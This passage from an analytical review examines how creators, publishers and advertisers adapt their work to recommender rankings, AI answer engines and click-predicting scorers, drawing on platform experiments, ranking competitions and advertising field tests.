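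All three results concern volume. The two video experiments also measured quality, but only by how viewers responded. Zeng and colleagues found no change in engagement with the treated users' videos, and Hu and colleagues found no clear change in the share of viewers who liked or commented on a video. However, Hu and colleagues could calculate these rates only for the 19% of creators who uploaded something, and the boost may have changed which creators uploaded. The boost also presumably showed videos to people who were less likely to enjoy them, which would lower the rates for the same video. Quality could therefore have improved slightly without raising the rates.

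There is much less evidence on variety. Hu and colleagues compared small and established creators using a concentration index, the sum of the squares of each topic's share of a creator's videos. The index is 1 for a creator who covers a single topic and lower for one whose videos are more varied. Small creators averaged 0.10 and established ones 0.15, and the researchers concluded that small creators add diversity to the platform.

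That conclusion is doubtful. A creator must post at least ten videos to have an index of 0.10, and this comparison covered one week. In the two-week experiment, more than half of the small creators posted nothing. Inactive creators may have counted as zeros, which would lower the average. Even a correct figure would describe variety within each creator's work, not across the platform.

*User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) reports a three-week test of a system designed to influence what creators make. The main measure of user engagement rose by 1.13%, and the paper presents this as evidence that many creators had begun to make more targeted work for niche groups. But better matching of existing videos to users would have had the same effect. Among creators with more than a thousand followers, the number active each day was 0.2% lower than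 in the comparison group in the first week and 0.48% higher in the third, so any response had barely begun. Only a comparison of the videos could show whether the work became more varied.

Many platforms want to know how much creators post. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025), for example, uses the number of creators who upload at least one item in a day as its main outcome for creators. Ten people who post the same joke add as much to this number as ten who post different jokes.

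These experiments also don't show what creators do when a feed starts to favour one kind of work. Hu and colleagues' boost applied to everything a creator posted, so it rewarded creators for posting more but not for posting something different. The models of competition for exposure discussed earlier are about which kind of work creators choose. To test them, a platform could raise the scores of some creators' documentaries but not their comedy, then count how many documentaries those creators made.

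Results from small groups may not carry over to a whole platform either. Viewers have limited time, so a platform can't give every creator 3.7 times the exposure. *Feedback Shaping* (2021), which describes a system for encouraging people to post on LinkedIn, notes that standard experiments assume treating one participant doesn't affect the others, and that creators who compete for the same audience break this assumption.

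### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially posts that friends and family discussed. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, from leaked internal documents, that the new system gave a post one point for a like and 30 for a substantial comment. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist whom CSMaP quotes, thought Twitter's 2023 weights were very similar.

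The documents contained the best-known example of creators responding to a ranking change. A Polish political party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, and said the algorithm was the reason. The head of the online publisher BuzzFeed also complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

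The documents are good evidence that Facebook rewarded comments, but much weaker evidence that the reward changed what parties and publishers produced. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own output, and the team had an obvious reason to blame Facebook for the tone of that output. Poland also held local elections in October 2018 and European and national elections in 2019, and parties often attack each other more during campaigns.

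A feed can show more angry posts even if nobody writes differently. Suppose that 20% of posts are angry and a new ranking gives each one three times as much exposure as other posts. Angry posts then account for 43% of what people see. A user would notice the change and might reasonably think that parties and publishers had changed their style.

Researchers could check the Polish estimate because the posts were public. Raters who didn't know the dates could judge the tone of the party's Facebook posts from before and after January 2018, and of its Twitter posts from the same weeks. If only the Facebook posts turned negative, the ranking change would be the likely cause. If the estimate is right, the variety of tones in the party's posts also fell, from 2.0 effective tones to 1.65.

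### Shorter introductions to songs

People often blame streaming for the disappearance of long introductions to pop songs. The explanation is plausible because Spotify counts a play only after 30 seconds, so an artist earns nothing from a listener who gives up during a slow opening.

The timing doesn't fit so well with streaming as the cause of shorter song introductions. *Drawing listener attention in popular music* (Léveillé Gauvin, 2018) analysed 303 songs that reached the US top ten between 1986 and 2015. Introductions averaged more than 20 seconds in the mid-1980s and about 5 seconds by the end of the period. Spotify launched in Europe in 2008 and in the United States in 2011. If introductions shortened at a steady rate, more than four-fifths of the decline happened before Spotify reached the United States.

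Streaming therefore didn't start the trend toward shorter introductions, though it may have sped it up. Léveillé Gauvin attributes the trend more broadly to competition for listeners' attention. CD players and digital files had already made it easy to skip a song, and the mix of genres in the charts changed over the same decades. To detect an additional effect of streaming, researchers would have to show that introductions shortened faster after it became common than the earlier trend predicts. That is difficult when introductions are already only a few seconds long.

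A sample of hits also can't show whether musicians changed what they recorded. If listeners became less patient, songs with short introductions would have filled the charts even if musicians were recording the same mixture as before. A study of complete albums, including songs that were never hits, would help to separate a change in listeners' taste from a change in what musicians recorded. Shorter introductions aren't necessarily worse, so the trend doesn't show that the quality of songs changed.

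### The 2026 rules on copied and AI-made work

In 2026 several platforms began to penalise work for how people made it, whatever response the ranker predicted:

- Snapchat announced on 31 July that fully AI-generated videos would no longer appear in its public recommendations, as Bell (2026), in *Snapchat is cracking down on AI slop in Spotlight*, reported. Creators can still use its AI tools to edit or enhance their videos, according to Ammon News' *Snapchat no longer rewards fully AI-generated Spotlight content* (2026).
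- LinkedIn added a button in July for reporting posts that seem like "AI slop". Gupta (2026), in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*, also reports that YouTube had closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers earlier in the year, under a policy against mass-produced videos.
- YouTube announced on 1 October that it would reduce the reach of Shorts that people re-upload from other creators "without adding anything of your own", as Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content*, reported. Meta and X had recently made similar changes, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Alters 'Shorts' Algorithm For Originality* (2026).

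One argument for such rules is that predicted responses work badly when most new videos are mediocre. Platforms often show a new video to a small trial audience and then to a larger one if it does well. In *After One-Click Video*, Zou and Xu (2026) give a hypothetical example in which 90% of good videos and 10% of mediocre ones pass the trial. If 5% of new videos are good, about a third of those that pass are good. If mass production reduces the share of good new videos to 0.05%, fewer than one in 200 of those that pass are good, even though the trial is just as accurate. The paper has no data from platforms.

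Lower reach may not discourage mass production, because creators can make up for it by uploading more. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale over Preference*, found this pattern on a Chinese video platform before the new rules existed. Over two months in 2025, they compared 2,497 creators who had started using the platform's AI video tool with matched creators who had not. The AI users typically uploaded about four more videos and got similar total views. In separate comparisons of matched videos, viewers were less likely to keep watching the AI-made ones, and the recommender showed them to fewer people.

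The platform's recommender was therefore already giving AI videos less exposure, apparently because viewers liked them less, but creators kept making them. This was not an experiment, so people who took up the new tool may have been planning to post more anyway. The comparison of creators measured how much they posted and their total views, but not how varied their videos were.

Judging by Zou and Xu's production figures, a penalty might have to be very large to work. Their team used to need five days to make a science video with animated graphics. With a language model writing code that draws the frames, the team can make three to five a day if someone checks each one, or about twenty if nobody does. Twenty a day is a hundred times the old rate, so a platform would have to cut each video's reach by more than 99% before someone working at that pace reached fewer people in total than before.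 Snapchat's complete exclusion from recommendations could therefore discourage mass production where a moderate reduction in reach would not, provided that Snapchat can recognise the videos.

News reports on the 2026 rules describe what the platforms intend, but there is little sign yet of published data on how creators have responded. By early December, YouTube's October rule was about nine weeks old. The French news outlets took around four months to make a lasting change after Instagram's first announcement, so a similar response to YouTube's rule would not appear until early 2027.

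Oberoi (2026) explains in *YouTube is cleaning up one of the worst parts of Shorts* that other people's clips can still appear in recommendations if the creator adds meaningful commentary, editing or storytelling. Channels that rely on such clips could start making original videos, give up, or do just enough to qualify. If an automated classifier decides what counts as meaningful, creators have a new score to optimise against, and a few seconds of commentary on each stolen clip might be enough to pass. YouTube would then record fewer plain copies, but viewers would be watching much the same videos.

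Creators will have trouble finding out which Shorts YouTube accepts as original. Rijo (2026), in *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*, notes that YouTube gave no start date, no recovery period and no screen where channels can check their status. This makes it harder for re-uploaders to learn how little they can change a clip without losing reach, and harder for creators whose original work has been misclassified to notice the mistake. Without a start date, outside researchers can't cleanly compare videos from before and after the change. YouTube could run a clean comparison itself by first applying the rule to a random subset of the affected channels and having people compare what those channels post with what the others post.

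## What happens when publishers compete for a ranking?

A ranking competition is a small laboratory version of the contest for places in a feed or search results. A few authors each write a short document for the same search query, such as "barbados", and a ranking function, the scorer here, puts the documents in order. The authors see the order and one another's texts, then revise and submit again without being told how the function works.

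*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) describes the first of these competitions, which involved 52 students. It ran for eight rounds and covered 31 queries, usually with five students competing on each. Everyone started from the same example document and wrote up to 150 words of plain text, and high ranks earned course credit. The ranking function combined signs that a document matched the query with signs of general quality, and it also rewarded students for moving away from the example. Students could borrow passages from rivals, but an exact duplicate went to the bottom of the ranking.

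Losing documents gradually came to resemble winning ones. Raifer and colleagues followed authors who lost at least four rounds in a row and then won. Their documents moved towards those of earlier winners on measures such as the share of query words and the variety of vocabulary, whether they had started with higher or lower values. This comparison leaves out losers who never recovered, so it may overstate how much the typical loser copied.

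A second test included all the losers. The researchers trained a model on how each document had changed since the last round and how similar it was to the last winner, without giving it any information about the ranking function. When the lead changed hands, the model identified the new winner about three times in four, compared with about one in four for guessing.

### Why losers copy the winner

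Copying a higher-ranked document is a sensible response to a hidden ranking function. Suppose that documents differ only in the share of the text that is about prices. The score peaks at some share, unknown to the authors, and falls on either side of it. Ann's document is 20% about prices and Ben's is 60%, and Ben's ranks first. If the peak were at 20% or below, the score would fall between 20% and 60%, and Ann's document would rank first. The peak must therefore be above 20%, so Ann can improve her score only by writing more about prices, as Ben does.

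Raifer and colleagues proved a general version of this for any ranking function with a single peak. In their model, publishers minimise regret, the most they could lose by not knowing the function. If publishers slightly prefer smaller edits, each loser should move to the nearest document that could still be the peak. Losers then move towards the last winner, and the winner stays put.

The ranking function in the student competitions did not have a single peak, and neither do those of the best search engines. Authors who know only past rankings may still act as if there were one. They can settle on the best of a poor set of documents, while nobody tries a very different text that would have outranked them all. Copying also spreads features of the winning document that had nothing to do with its success.

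Authors in a ranking competition can see which rival won, unlike the logo designers in Gross's contests. But real publishers often want to rank for several queries, as in the competitions that *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) analyses, so there may be no single winner to copy. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025) note in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* that a competition may never reach a stable outcome when there are more variations of a query.

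### Steering authors with a false winner

If authors copy whatever ranks first, a mistake at the top of the ranking should spread. *Driving the Herd* (Goren, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 100 students in 240 five-round competitions. Each competition had only two students. The other documents came mostly from the 2017 competitions, although the students didn't know that.

In 150 of the competitions, the researchers wrote a document themselves and fixed it in first place, whatever its score. The topic behind the query "barbados" was the island's history, and the planted documents for it show how the method worked:

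| Planted document | Example for "barbados" | How students responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covers one sub-topic | A description of the national flag | Their documents moved towards that sub-topic |
| Misses the topic | The story of a local pirate | Human judges found their documents much less relevant |
| Very short | Two sentences on the island's size | They cut their documents sharply for four rounds, then lengthened them slightly |
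| Avoids the query words | A history that calls the island "Bimshire" | They removed query words, then began to put them back |

All four effects were statistically significant. The short planted documents averaged 30 words, compared with 133 for the example documents. The most striking effect was that students removed query words, even though they were taking a course on search engines and knew that query words usually improve a document's ranking.

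The pirate stories lowered quality outright, because people searching for the topic would have found less about it. A planted document on a sub-topic also reduced relevance to the main topic, and that relevance had only partly recovered by the last round.

In another 60 competitions, Goren and colleagues biased the ranking function towards one sub-topic instead of planting a document. The students' vocabulary moved towards that sub-topic even more strongly than when they had a document to copy. But human judges did not find their texts significantly more relevant to it than to a second sub-topic that nobody had promoted. The students had raised their scores by using the sub-topic's vocabulary, without clearly writing more about it.

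The late reversals in length and query words probably happened because the experimenters put the planted documents in first place regardless of their scores. The ranking function still scored the students' own documents, so imitating the planted one often lowered their rank, and some students seem to have noticed. A function that actually overrated pirate stories would reward the imitators, so they would have no reason to stop.

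### Language models as authors

Student competitions are slow to organise, so researchers have begun to use language models in place of student authors. In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) compared a seven-round student competition with 30-round competitions between copies of Llama 3.1, a small open model. Both kinds of competition had four authors per query and the same ranking function. Each copy of the model played a different character, such as an English teacher or a professional editor.

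Documents grew more alike in both the students' and the models' competitions. The similarity between the two least similar documents for each query rose over the rounds and was higher among the models than among the students. The models copied outright only slightly more than the students did. After seven rounds, the students had an average of 3.8 distinct documents out of four, and the models had 3.75 or 3.6, depending on the prompt.

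This comparison probably exaggerates how much more models converge than people do. One model wrote all the documents in a game, while the students were different people. Student competitions have also penalised copying, which discourages duplicates. A fairer test would have different models compete with one another.

The models' documents were less diverse but not clearly worse. Human raters checked whether the top-ranked documents were valid text rather than spam or strings of keywords. The models' documents scored between 2.3 and 2.7 out of 3, and the students' scored about 2.1. The students' documents were slightly more relevant to the query.

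How much the models copied depended on the model and its prompt. When Google's Gemma 2 played all five authors in a game, only about 2.5 distinct documents remained at the end. Llama copied more when its prompt showed whole ranked lists than when it showed pairs of documents. Telling the models not to copy produced more distinct documents, but their quality and relevance were lower in most rounds. Changing the ranking function made almost no difference.

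In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) went further by training the models that wrote the documents. They simulated competitions on 450 queries, then trained the models to prefer the kind of document that had come first over the kind that had come last. The best of the trained models won 60% of rounds against four untrained rivals built on other models, and the best rival won 11%.

A single author trained in this way made the ranked lists more varied, because it revised its text more heavily between rounds than its rivals did. As the number of trained authors rose from one to five, the documents for a query generally became more alike, but their ranking scores did not differ significantly. Training had given one author an advantage over untrained rivals, which disappears when all the authors are trained. All the trained authors were copies of one model with the same training, so these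 results may again overstate how much independent publishers would converge.

Relevance to the query mostly improved. In the first round, human judges rated the trained author's documents 2.73 out of 3 and an untrained rival's 1.83. By round 30, when the rivals were built on other models, the scores were 2.80 and 2.77. In this case, competition narrowed the gap between authors by raising the weaker one's score.

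Documents could also drift from what they originally said. In a separate one-round test, *RLRF* measured how much of an edited text followed from the original. The trained author scored 0.41 and students scored 0.79. The trained author's low score may reflect a weakness of small models, because a larger untrained version of Gemma scored 0.94.

Publishers may have another reason to write alike. Nachimovsky and colleagues found that a language model was better at promoting a document when the ranking function used the same model. If publishers noticed this, many might switch to the ranker's model, and their texts could become more similar even if nobody copied a rival.

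### Writing for AI answer engines

An AI answer engine finds web pages, writes an answer from them and cites some of its sources, so publishers compete for citations as well as for places in a list of links. Marketers call trying to win citations generative engine optimisation (GEO). Martinez (2026) reviewed 45 GEO studies in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* and found much weaker evidence than the industry's claims suggest.

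The best-known figure, a gain of "up to 40%", comes from an experiment in which researchers gave a language model five web pages per query and edited one of them. They then measured that page's share of the answer, giving more weight to earlier passages. Adding quotations raised the share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. The model had already received the page, so the experiment did not test whether an answer engine would have found it. The shares add up to 100%, so any gain is a loss for another page. When researchers added citations to sources instead, the fifth-placed page gained 115% and the first-placed page lost 30%.

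Later tests were less favourable. C-SEO Bench tested such rewriting methods across 54 combinations of method and subject area, and only three showed a significant improvement. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce between one and three such results. Gains also shrank as more competitors adopted the same method.

A page may have to pass several scorers in turn, and changes that raise its score with the last can make it fail the first. SAGEO Arena, a test with 171,003 documents, included the earlier steps that find and sort pages. In this test, rewriting the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 and left it with 6% fewer citations.

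Winners are also harder to identify than in a student competition. Martinez cites an audit that compared Google results two months apart. The pages cited by AI Overviews overlapped by only 18%, compared with 45% for ordinary results. A publisher may therefore copy today's most cited page shortly before Google stops citing it.

Some businesses rely on volume instead. *GEOHunter* (2026) traced a paid promotion network across three Chinese publishing platforms and found 1,985 accounts and an estimated 466,357 promotional placements. The network accounted for 4.5% to 20% of the retrievable pages that nine answer engines cited, depending on how strictly the researchers attributed pages to it. It is unclear from these shares whether the wording of the articles helped, since a network this large would get some citations through volume alone. The findings suggest that counting cited pages can overstate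 the diversity of sources, because many accounts may belong to one operation.

### Twenty rounds of rewriting for an AI ranker

Most GEO studies edit a page once. Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, simulated what happens when many publishers keep editing for the same ranker. They took real documents from six areas, with 20 queries in each and five to ten documents per query, and ran the following loop for 20 rounds:

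1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents for each query five times in shuffled order, and the researchers averaged the ranks.
2. A statistical model compared the top 10% of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length, headings, statistics and similarity to the query. It picked the five features that best separated the two groups and set the winners' average on each as a target.
3. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29% of the losing documents to move them towards those targets, with instructions to keep the facts and invent nothing.

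Every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the documents from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Using different models for ranking, rewriting and judging reduces the risk that a model favours its own style. The judge's ratings correlated at 0.58 with those of three people on a sample of 60 documents.

The main result concerns alignment, the rank correlation between how closely a document fits the current winning profile and how good the judge thinks it is. It fell in all six areas, by 0.068 on average. The table gives averages over five runs, with similarity measured by embeddings:

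| Area | Alignment, start → end | Quality, start → end | Similarity, start → end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.731 → 0.720 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.334 → 0.348 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.406 → 0.419 |
| Web | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.513 → 0.517 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.517 → 0.524 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.626 → 0.628 |

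Quality hardly changed in most areas. It rose by about 0.1 points in retail and fell by 0.18 in books, and the average across all six areas fell by 0.03. The documents also barely became more alike. However, the winning profile became a worse guide to quality.

But the profile was a poor guide to quality from the beginning. Even at the highest starting correlation, 0.202, fit to the profile accounted for about 4% of the variation in quality ranks. Alignment also doesn't measure how well the ranker recognises good documents. It is based on only five features, which the simulation chooses again each round. If the new features are less informative, alignment can fall even when the ranker is as accurate as before.

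To check whether rewriting alone would have the same effect, Gao, Su and colleagues repeated the simulation in three areas with randomly chosen targets. Alignment changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main runs. This supports the researchers' conclusion that chasing the ranker's preferences contributes to the loss of alignment.

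The comparison is noisy, though. In debate, alignment before any rewriting was 0.104 in the main runs and 0.009 in the random-target runs, a gap larger than the fall that the control is meant to help explain. Alignment also fluctuated during the runs. In news it was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, so a slightly shorter simulation would have shown a fall in only five of the six areas. The drop in all six is suggestive, but its size is uncertain.

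### Why the studies disagree about similarity

Documents converged in the student and language-model competitions but hardly at all in *CHASE*. The most likely reason is that the students and models saw the winning text and could copy its sentences, examples and subject matter, whereas the rewriter in *CHASE* never saw a winning document. It received targets such as more headings or shorter sentences, which two writers can meet with quite different texts. One of the 25 features was a document's distinctiveness, for which the rewriter was told to differentiate the text from others on the topic.

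Documents in *CHASE* also had less room to converge. In a ranking competition, everyone writes about the same topic and can say the same things about it. The retail documents in *CHASE* described different products, and the rewriter had to preserve the facts, so an accurate description of a kettle couldn't become very similar to one of a toaster. Documents were also rewritten less often. One that never won would be rewritten about six times in 20 rounds, while authors in the other competitions could revise every round.

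Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. *CHASE* reports the mean similarity over all pairs of documents for a query, while *CSP* reports the similarity of the least similar pair and the number of distinct documents. Suppose there are five documents and every pair has a similarity of 0.50. One loser could copy the winner exactly, or all five could drift slightly closer together:

| | Mean similarity | Least similar pair | Distinct documents |
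| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5 |
| One loser copies the winner | 0.55 | 0.50 | 4 |
| All five drift together | 0.55 | 0.55 | 5 |

The mean can't distinguish the two cases, and each of the other measures misses one of them.

Embeddings that mostly capture topic may also have missed the kind of convergence *CHASE* was most likely to produce. Its rewriter was designed to push documents towards a common form, but two product pages could adopt the same length, headings and bullet points and still count as different. A measure of layout and style might have shown the documents growing more alike.

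An experiment could separate these explanations by giving two groups of authors the same starting documents and the same ranker, then showing one group the full winning text and the other only a list of its features. If convergence comes from seeing the text, the first group should converge more on every measure of content, even if both groups use the same headings.

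## What happens when advertisements are written to a predicted response?

Publishers competing for a search ranking have to guess what the ranking function rewards. An advertising platform has better information because it holds the results of many A/B tests, in which different people saw different versions of the same advertisement. It can train a scorer on those results, use the scorer to guide a language model that writes new versions, and then test those versions on real people. Advertising is therefore one of the few areas where researchers can check whether optimised work does as well as predicted.

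### Learning from past A/B tests

Click rates from different campaigns are hard to compare, because the audience, the season and the placement all affect them. A dull email to loyal customers may get more clicks than a brilliant one to strangers. Developers therefore usually train the scorer on pairs of versions from the same test, and it learns only which of the two did better. The standard formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each version a score s:

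probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

Training adjusts the scorer until the formula gives high probabilities to the results that occurred. If two versions have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.3 means a 57% chance, and a lead of 1 means 73%. Adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the scores can rank versions but can't predict click rates.

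*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of this model that scores edits. Given three versions from one past test, the scorer learns to rate changing the middle performer into the best version above changing it into the worst.

Developers can then use the scorer to choose among the text generator's drafts and guide its revisions, without changing the generator. Or they can train the generator to write text that scores higher.

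### Three rounds of refinement

Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, left the generator unchanged. Their procedure starts from an advertisement written by a person:

1. A language model writes five alternatives.
2. The scorer ranks them.
3. The language model reads the ranked list, notes what separates the top from the bottom, and writes five more.
4. The scorer ranks all ten, and the top one goes to a human reviewer.

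To find out how many rounds of refinement were worthwhile, they trained two scorers on past tests from different advertisers. One guided the revisions, and the other was a held-out scorer. The table gives the average gain over the first drafts, and the last column converts the held-out gain into a predicted win rate:

| Rounds of refinement | Gain, guiding scorer | Gain, held-out scorer | Predicted wins against a first draft |
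| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.355 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.221 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.160 | 54% |

The first round's gain appears real, since the held-out scorer rated it at least as highly as the guiding scorer did. In the second round, the guiding score rose slightly while the held-out score lost more than a third of its gain. By the third round, the held-out score had lost more than half of its gain, although the text still scored above the first drafts. Over-optimisation therefore began in only the second round, and Lee and colleagues used a single round in practice.

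Both scorers were trained on the same kind of test, so they may share errors that this check can't reveal. The predicted gains are also modest. After one round, the typical text scored higher than 91% of first drafts on the held-out scorer but was predicted to win only about 59% of comparisons with them, evidently because most drafts have similar scores.

### A test of 50 emails

The main field test used a smaller scorer, trained only on the advertiser's own past experiments, so the results above don't directly describe its accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested 50 versions of a promotional email, ten written by people and 40 refined by AI, on 5.1 million recipients in three batches. They divided the first batch equally among the versions. In later batches, they sent each version to a share of recipients proportional to its estimated chance of being the best, a method called Thompson sampling.

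The version with the highest score finished 43rd of 50 in open rate, below the average human version. The version that people opened most was only 19th by score. Yet that version beat the best human one by 45.1%, and five other AI-refined versions beat it too. Anyone who had sent out the top-scoring email would have done badly, while anyone who had tested the top 30 would have found the best:

| Shortlist by score | How many of the six best versions it contains | Average for a random shortlist |
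| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Top 20 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Top 30 | 5 | 3.6 |

The score was thus poor at choosing a winner and more useful for building a shortlist. The evidence that it helps with shortlisting is thin, though, because 30 emails chosen at random from the 50 would include at least five of the six best about 22% of the time.

Most of the scorer's benefit may have come from selecting drafts before the test. Only the top draft from each run of ten went to human review, so the 40 AI versions came from at least 400 drafts. Majka and El-Mhamdi's result on works above a threshold implies that even a useful score can have almost no relation to quality among these high-scoring drafts. But the test can't show how much the scorer contributed, because recipients were sent neither the rejected drafts nor any AI text written without the scorer.

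The comparison with human writers is also uneven, because it set 40 AI versions against ten human ones. If the two groups had the same average quality and spread, the AI versions would still take all six top places about a quarter of the time. At most half of the AI versions beat the average human version. The advertiser gained a few excellent emails among many ordinary ones, which is enough if a test can find them. Two smaller trials had similar results. The best AI version beat the best human one by 46.7% in a push-notification campaign (ten AI versions against three human ones) and by 36.2% in another email campaign (25 against seven).

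Lee and colleagues also simulated how many opens would be lost during testing, taking the measured open rates as the true ones. With 100,000 recipients, the ten human versions and the top 30 AI versions, both an even split and Thompson sampling reliably found an email better than the best human one. Thompson sampling lost about 65% fewer opens to weak versions than the even split did. With only the top ten AI versions on the list, neither method could find a better email, because the list didn't contain one.

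Opens, like clicks, are only a proxy for sales. Lee and colleagues don't report purchase data, which they describe as noisier and slower to arrive, so the 45.1% doesn't measure a gain in sales.

### Facebook text trained on clicks

Since November 2023, Facebook's advertising tool has offered advertisers AI-written variations of their own text. The first models were trained to imitate a curated set of rewrites. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement, AdLlama, trained to write text that gets a high score from a model that predicts clicks.

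They trained their scorer on about seven million pairs of human-written texts. The two texts in each pair had the same image, title and targeting. On new pairs, the scorer picked the text with the higher click rate about 57% of the time. Some of its mistakes are probably due to random variation in clicks. With 2,000 views each, the minimum they accepted, an advertisement with a true click rate of 3.0% will get more clicks than one with a rate of 3.3% nearly 30% of the time.

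In the normal model used earlier, 57% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. The highest-scoring draft out of 50 would then be about half a standard deviation better than average. A scorer that is barely better than guessing on any one pair can therefore still help select a better draft from a large batch.

Jiang and colleagues trained the generator to maximise

score − β × (KL divergence from the starting model) − α × (length of the text)

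The length penalty was needed because the model tended to write longer and longer text. Even with the penalty, after enough training the score kept rising while the text became irrelevant or repetitive. The researchers attributed this to over-optimisation, and used a held-out scorer and a small set of human preferences to choose which version of the model to keep. They describe the decline in quality but don't give measurements of it.

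In early 2024 they randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the better of the two imitation models for ten weeks. The click-through rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the imitation model, a relative gain of 6.7% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.7% to 13%). Without statistical adjustment, the gain was 13%. Both groups had an AI tool, so the experiment measures the effect of training on clicks, not of using AI to write advertisements.

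Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, but they did not create more advertisements. Facebook's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so clicks could have risen partly because the system had more texts to choose from, even if the average text was no better.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that AdLlama substantially improves advertisers' return on investment, but their results don't include purchases. They describe clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily. If the extra clicks came mainly from people who were only curious, advertisers who pay per click could be worse off.

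### Training on live clicks in online shops

Because these scorers are so weak, some online retailers skip them and train text generators directly on measured clicks. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, did this with product titles at the Chinese retailer Taobao. For two weeks, they tested five AI-written titles for each of 200,000 products against the existing human-written title. Each AI title with a higher click rate than the human title became a training example, paired with that human title.

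Noise limits this method too. In an early version, a model trained on products with at most 100 views picked the better title in 52.3% of test pairs, while one trained on products with more than 500 views did so in 57.6%. Chen and colleagues therefore ran two copies of the two-week test at the same time, and halved a pair's weight if the AI title didn't win in both. They also gave more weight to larger wins.

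They then compared several methods on a million other products:

| How the AI wrote the title | Change in click rate compared with human titles |
| --- | --- |
| From a simple prompt | −9.8% |
| By imitating the style of a successful title | −0.6% |
| After training on the best winning titles | +0.9% |
| After training on winning and losing pairs | +3.5% |
| After training on weighted pairs | +4.8% |

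A capable language model without click data did worse than the people who normally write these titles. With click data it did better, but the gain was much smaller when Taobao used the method across all its traffic. Clicks rose by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02%. If sellers pay for each click, that revenue would rise with clicks even if shoppers bought no more.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also avoided using a scorer in *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, a study of advertising images at the retailer JD.com. Earlier scorers had reached only about 58% accuracy on images. Zhang and colleagues first identified 28 visual attributes associated with clicks and trained a model to suggest edits to those attributes. They then refined the model using the clicks that the edited images received.

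In a one-week test at JD.com with about 20 million views, the edited images got 6.86% more clicks than the originals. Suggestions from Google's Gemini, which did not have this training, raised clicks by about 5.5%, so most of the gain was available from a strong general model. An earlier method built around a click scorer raised clicks by 0.2%.

Measuring clicks avoids the overestimates that prediction can produce, apart from those due to luck in the test, but clicks are still a proxy and take weeks to collect.

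### Testing on simulated consumers

Language models can also simulate an audience's response. In an example from *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025), the model receives one person's answers to earlier survey questions, such as where they live and how much schooling they have. It is then given an advertisement and rates its effectiveness from 1 to 5 as that person would. A company can repeat this with hundreds of simulated people in minutes.

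Some reported results are encouraging. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) used simulated people, based on records of real behaviour, to predict the direction of the result correctly in 75% to 80% of cases across 40 A/B tests.

Accuracy figures like this depend on how often the new version wins. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, examined 337 web page tests with a recorded winner, and the new version won 76% of them. Someone who always bet on the new version would have been right that often without looking at the pages.

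Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells this kind of prediction, so the unfavourable results are fairly credible. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged 330 of the tests from screenshots, with 16 to 20 votes per test. Its agreement with the real results, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among tests with a statistically significant winner, kappa was 0.11, and the true value could be zero. A larger Gemini model did no better. Fifteen human experts largely agreed with one another but did no better than chance.

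Dooskin estimates that 16 of the panel's votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. On 31 tests where the panel was unanimous, a separate run gave the same answer every time. But across all 33 unanimous calls in that part of the study, the panel was right less often than someone who always bet on the new version would have been. Hundreds of simulated shoppers from one model may likewise provide little more information than a few independent opinions.

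Jung and An used a mixture of eight simulated personalities to pick the winner from pairs of Upworthy headlines, and it was right in 71.0% of 600 pairs. Opus 5.5 got 70.2% on the same pairs without any personalities. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2% on the full set of pairs after training on clicks. For headlines, training on what readers did improved predictions more than using a larger model or more detailed simulated personalities.

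In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) of Spotify examined how well simulated responses measure the size of an effect. On Upworthy data, the effect estimated from simulated responses was only 39% of the effect on real readers. The researchers closed the gap by calibrating the simulated responses against human ones.

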